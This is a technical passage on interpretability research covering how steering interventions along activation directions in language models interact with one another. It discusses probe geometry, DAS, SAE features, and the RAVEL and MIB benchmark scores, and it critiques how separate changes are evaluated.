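Suppose a layer represents "in French" and "mentions a dog" along the orthogonal directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with values $f$ and $d$. Later layers compute a score for the English word "dog" as the next word. The score should be high when the text mentions a dog, unless the text is in French:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(d) - \mathrm{ReLU}(f + d - 1)$$

| Activations | $f$ | $d$ | Score for "dog" |
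|---|---|---|---|
| English text, no dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English text with a dog | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| French text, no dog | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French text with a dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English text, no dog, steered by 3 towards French | 3 | 0 | −2 |

Adding 1 along the French direction lowers the score from 1 to 0 if the text mentions a dog, but has no effect if it doesn't. A larger step changes the score in both cases. If the later layers were linear, the same step would have the same effect on every text.

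The network in this example is working correctly. The dog reading is still 1 after the change, and later layers used the language to determine the word. But a researcher who looks only at the output would record that changing the French direction also affected the dog reading.

Normalisation also makes orthogonal directions affect each other. RMSNorm leaves the activations $(1, 1)$ unchanged. If a researcher adds 6 along the first axis, the activations become $(7, 1)$, which RMSNorm rescales to $(1.4, 0.2)$. The second value falls by 80%, although the researcher changed only the first. A change along one direction can also affect others through attention. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) found that steering the query vectors also changes which positions a model attends to, and that this accounts for the resulting loss of general ability.

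A dot product can still predict the effect of a small step on an output. It uses the gradient of the output with respect to the activations instead of the probe vector, and this gradient varies from input to input. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that, for small steps, the gradient predicted the effect of steering a learned feature better than the weights of trained probes did, for every pair of feature and target tested. The gradient still usually gave the right sign when the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most predictions were badly wrong.

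### Scoring an intervention

A test of separate change has to check that the intervention changes the target property and that it leaves the other properties alone. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, split activation space into a subspace for one concept and its orthogonal complement. For the first check, they require the subspace to contain all the information about the concept and the complement to contain none of it. For the second, they require the complement to keep all the other information and the subspace to contain none of it.

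Correlations complicate these conditions. In Guerner and colleagues' example, a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Number can then be inferred from the verb, so removing all information about number would also remove information about the verb. They avoid this by combining the concept part of one text's activations with the remaining part of the activations from another, independently chosen text.

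With this method, a single direction was enough to control whether GPT-2 and Llama 2 produced singular or plural verbs. The method did not work for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2. The gender direction passed the second half of the test, since it contained little other information and removing it did little damage to the rest. It failed the first half because it held only about a third of the model's information about gender.

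*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned the two questions into a benchmark. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with attributes such as country, continent and language. For example, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the candidate unit's value with the value it has in a sentence about Tokyo. If the unit encodes the continent, the model's answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same replacement should not change its answer to "People in Paris speak".

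The Cause score is the share of target answers that change correctly, and the Iso score is the share of other answers that stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on prompts it had answered correctly, using either new entities or new wordings.

| What the method replaces | New entities (%) | New wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
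| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace found with probes | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A subspace found by distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Selected neurons, also trained on Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search, also trained on Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would average about 50%, with an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near zero. The SAE features did no better than that, and the best method scored only 10 to 16 points higher. *PLOT* (2026) makes a similar objection to mixed test sets. It tests replacements that should change the target separately from those that should not, although most accuracies in its main text are averages over both.

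### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace by training directly on interventions. It starts with $k$ random orthogonal directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $U$, and replaces the part of the activations in their subspace:

$$h' = h + UU^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h)$$

Training adjusts $U$ until the model gives the answer that the replacement should produce. The highest-scoring version also penalises changes to the other attributes.

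DAS therefore assumes that the subspace it changes is orthogonal to everything it keeps, which can prevent it from replacing one feature correctly without changing another. For example, the two features 37 degrees apart might both have the value 0 in the representation being changed, and the values 2 and 1 in the source. Replacing only the first feature requires a change along $w_1 = (1, 0)$. But DAS reads and writes with the same vectors, so it copies the source's entire first coordinate and sets the feature to 2.8. Reading the source with the biorthogonal probe vector and writing along $w_1$ would give the correct value, 2.

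This matters for one of Huang and colleagues' main findings, that none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The researchers take this shared failure as a sign that the model's knowledge is entangled. However, all five methods rely on orthogonal projections, so they would also fail if the attributes were separable but not at right angles. As in the example with French and dogs, later layers might also infer the language from the country, since Japanese would be a reasonable guess if Paris were in Japan.

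Because DAS trains on the model's outputs, it may also find directions that change the answer more than the network's own representation does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) re-examined CausalGym, an earlier benchmark of linguistic tasks. It found that the median score of DAS was two to three times that of replacing the entire activation vector, even though full replacement should transfer all the information in the layer. The paper also measured selectivity by subtracting the score on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS was no more selective than full replacement at seven of nine model sizes.

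### Neurons, learned features and subspaces since 2025

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared the same kinds of unit on newer models and more tasks in *MIB*. For neurons (here the coordinates of the activation vector), principal components and SAE features, they trained a mask to select the best set for each property, so every method had some supervision. DAS did best overall, and SAE features did no better than neurons. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported that one team got clearly better results by adding a nonlinear function (tanh) to DAS.

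The table shows the results for attributes of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. Half of the interventions should change the answer, so doing nothing would again score about 50%.

| What the method replaces | Continent (%) | Country (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 |
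| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 |
| DAS subspace | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 |

DAS did much better on multiple-choice questions, where it had to separate the position of the right answer from its letter. At its best layer in Gemma-2-2B, it changed the position correctly in 93% of cases and the letter in 97%. For the carried 1 in two-digit addition, no method did better than chance in Gemma-2-2B. Mueller and colleagues note that the model may not have such a variable. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the researcher looked for the wrong unit.

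High scores are also ambiguous because, as Arad and colleagues warn, a nonlinear method may be flexible enough to learn the variable instead of finding it in the network. DAS is still a common point of comparison, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares its method with DAS subspaces of the same size.

SAE features have done better in tests designed for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports RAVEL scores between 73% and 75% for several recent autoencoders, with Cause scores of about 70% and Iso scores of about 77%. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 results because the setup was different. The autoencoders also had 400 or 800 active features per input, far more than could stay distinguishable under the coherence condition. Another common test, used in *AbsTopK*, removes the learned features for one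 class of text and checks whether only the probe for that class loses accuracy. This tests whether the readings are separate, but it doesn't test the model's own output.

### Separate features with shared effects

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate can also be changed separately. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most learned features predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features.

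Next, they set the feature that best predicted a concept value to five times its highest activation, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the effect on every concept. They defined selectivity as the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects were larger than the intended effect in total, though smaller individually. For example, changing sentiment can affect eight values of other concepts, so a selectivity of 0.5 would mean that the average side effect was a quarter the size of the intended one. A few features were much more selective than average.

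Interactions between features don't seem to be the cause, because steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98. In the example with French and dogs, the effects don't add up, because the effect of one feature depends on the other. The additive pattern suggests that each direction affects several concepts by itself, as happens when $v_i \cdot w_j$ is not zero for the probe vectors that later layers effectively use. Mueller, Lee and colleagues conclude that a lack of interaction between two features is not enough to show that each controls only one concept.

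The study used only simple sentences and very large steps, and the features that best detect a concept may not be the ones that control it. The researchers also did not measure angles, so their results are only indirect evidence about orthogonality. Wollschläger and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2025, finding that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent under intervention.

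A learned direction may match a true feature and still fail to control it as intended. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives two reasons from experiments on toy models. An autoencoder's decoder direction may match the feature while its encoder never activates when the feature is present, so switching the learned feature off has no effect. Researchers also usually match directions by absolute cosine, which counts a direction and its opposite as equally good matches, even though steering along the opposite direction lowers the feature instead of raising it.

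### Predicting whether steering will work

Steering vectors often have uneven effects even on the behaviour they target. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Steering was more reliable when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation also predict steerability across several model families.

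Braun also found that different styles of training prompt produced vectors with clearly different directions but similar effects. Two vectors have the same effect on an output if they differ only in directions that don't affect it, so successful steering isn't enough to identify a unit's direction.

These measures predict whether the target will change, but not whether other behaviours will stay the same. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tries to predict these side effects for 67 behaviours in three language models, using probes and a learned model of how changes spread. It treats side effects as asymmetric, and cites earlier evidence that the similarity of two vectors predicts the outcome poorly. A cosine may be inadequate because it is the same in both directions, while the effects of adding a vector can differ. Steering feature $j$ changes the reading of $i$ by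 $\alpha\,(v_i \cdot w_j)$, whereas steering $i$ changes the reading of $j$ by $\alpha\,(v_j \cdot w_i)$.

### Combining steering vectors

The simplest way to steer several traits at once is to add their vectors together. *ORBIT* (2026) measured cosines between vectors for different tones in one layer of a language model and found −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". If the vectors have length 1 and later layers use a tied readout, adding the first pair gives each trait 55% of the intended change, and adding the second pair gives each 146%. The vectors also differed in length, so the longest could dominate the sum. *ORBIT* proposes rotating the activations within separate planes instead of adding vectors to them.

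A common alternative is to make the vectors orthogonal before adding them. To do this for $w_1$, one subtracts its projection onto $w_2$. For the two features 37 degrees apart, this gives

$$w_1^\perp = w_1 - 0.8\,w_2 = (0.36, -0.48)$$

Whether $w_1^\perp$ is better than $w_1$ depends on how later layers read the features.

| Vector added | Biorthogonal probes: feature 1 | Biorthogonal probes: feature 2 | Tied readout: feature 1 | Tied readout: feature 2 |
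|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.8 |
| $w_1^\perp$ | +1 | −0.8 | +0.36 | 0 |

With a tied readout, the subtraction removes the side effect but also weakens the intended effect. With biorthogonal probes, making $w_1$ orthogonal creates a side effect where there was none, and turns $w_1$ into a multiple of the probe vector $v_1$, which is a poor choice for steering by the earlier formula.

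Experiments have given similarly mixed results. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that training language models not to abandon correct answers when a user merely objects often made them worse at correcting wrong answers when a user provides evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, on a fact-checking dataset, the training reduced unjustified changes of answer by 33 percentage points and justified corrections by about 50.

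The steering directions for the two behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84. Part of this overlap may come from how the researchers calculated the directions. For each one, they subtracted the activations without feedback from those with feedback, so both directions include whatever represents the arrival of feedback.

Ma and colleagues then made the two directions orthogonal before steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They called a setting selective if unjustified changes did not increase and justified corrections increased under both ways of presenting the evidence.

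| Model | Selective settings before | Selective settings after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 1 |
| Total, out of 36 | 5 | 10 |

The number of successful settings doubled, but 26 of the 36 still failed, and the best setting for Gemma-3-4B used the original directions. The one successful setting for Qwen3-8B did not reduce unjustified changes. Differences in how the models read the two directions could explain why the method helped only some models, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

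*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) combines orthogonal vectors with limits on the size of each step. It reports more robust steering but acknowledges that interference remains. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate. The paper attributes this partly to training examples that showed both traits, although the researchers designed them to show only one. Subtracting one vector from another doesn't correct for such examples, because neither vector represents a single trait.

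### When a property can be detected but not changed separately

If a researcher can read a property reliably but cannot change it without changing others, it may still count as a unit. Some properties cannot vary separately in the world either. A city cannot move from France to Japan and stay in Europe, but country and continent are different properties, and a network may have a direction for each. Requiring that each property can be changed alone would reject both directions because of a fact about geography. Interventions can also push activations into states that no input produces, where later layers may behave unpredictably. And for someone who only wants to monitor a model, a reliable reading is enough, even if steering with the direction changes other properties.

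The argument against relying on detection alone is that detection is too easy. Probes can recover hidden numbers from networks with random weights, and they can detect "red" in a layer that only has neurons for combinations of colour and shape. Without an intervention, researchers cannot tell such properties from the ones a network uses. Anyone who wants to correct a model's behaviour also needs to know what else the correction will change.

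The second argument is stronger if "unit" means a part of the network's computation, but it only requires an intervention to show that the network uses the property. An intervention can show this even if related properties also change, though those side effects need an explanation. If changing a city's country also changes its language, the two may share a direction, or a later layer may compute the language from the country. Measuring the language in the same layer, immediately after the change, would help distinguish these cases, but the scores in RAVEL and MIB depend only on the model's final answer.
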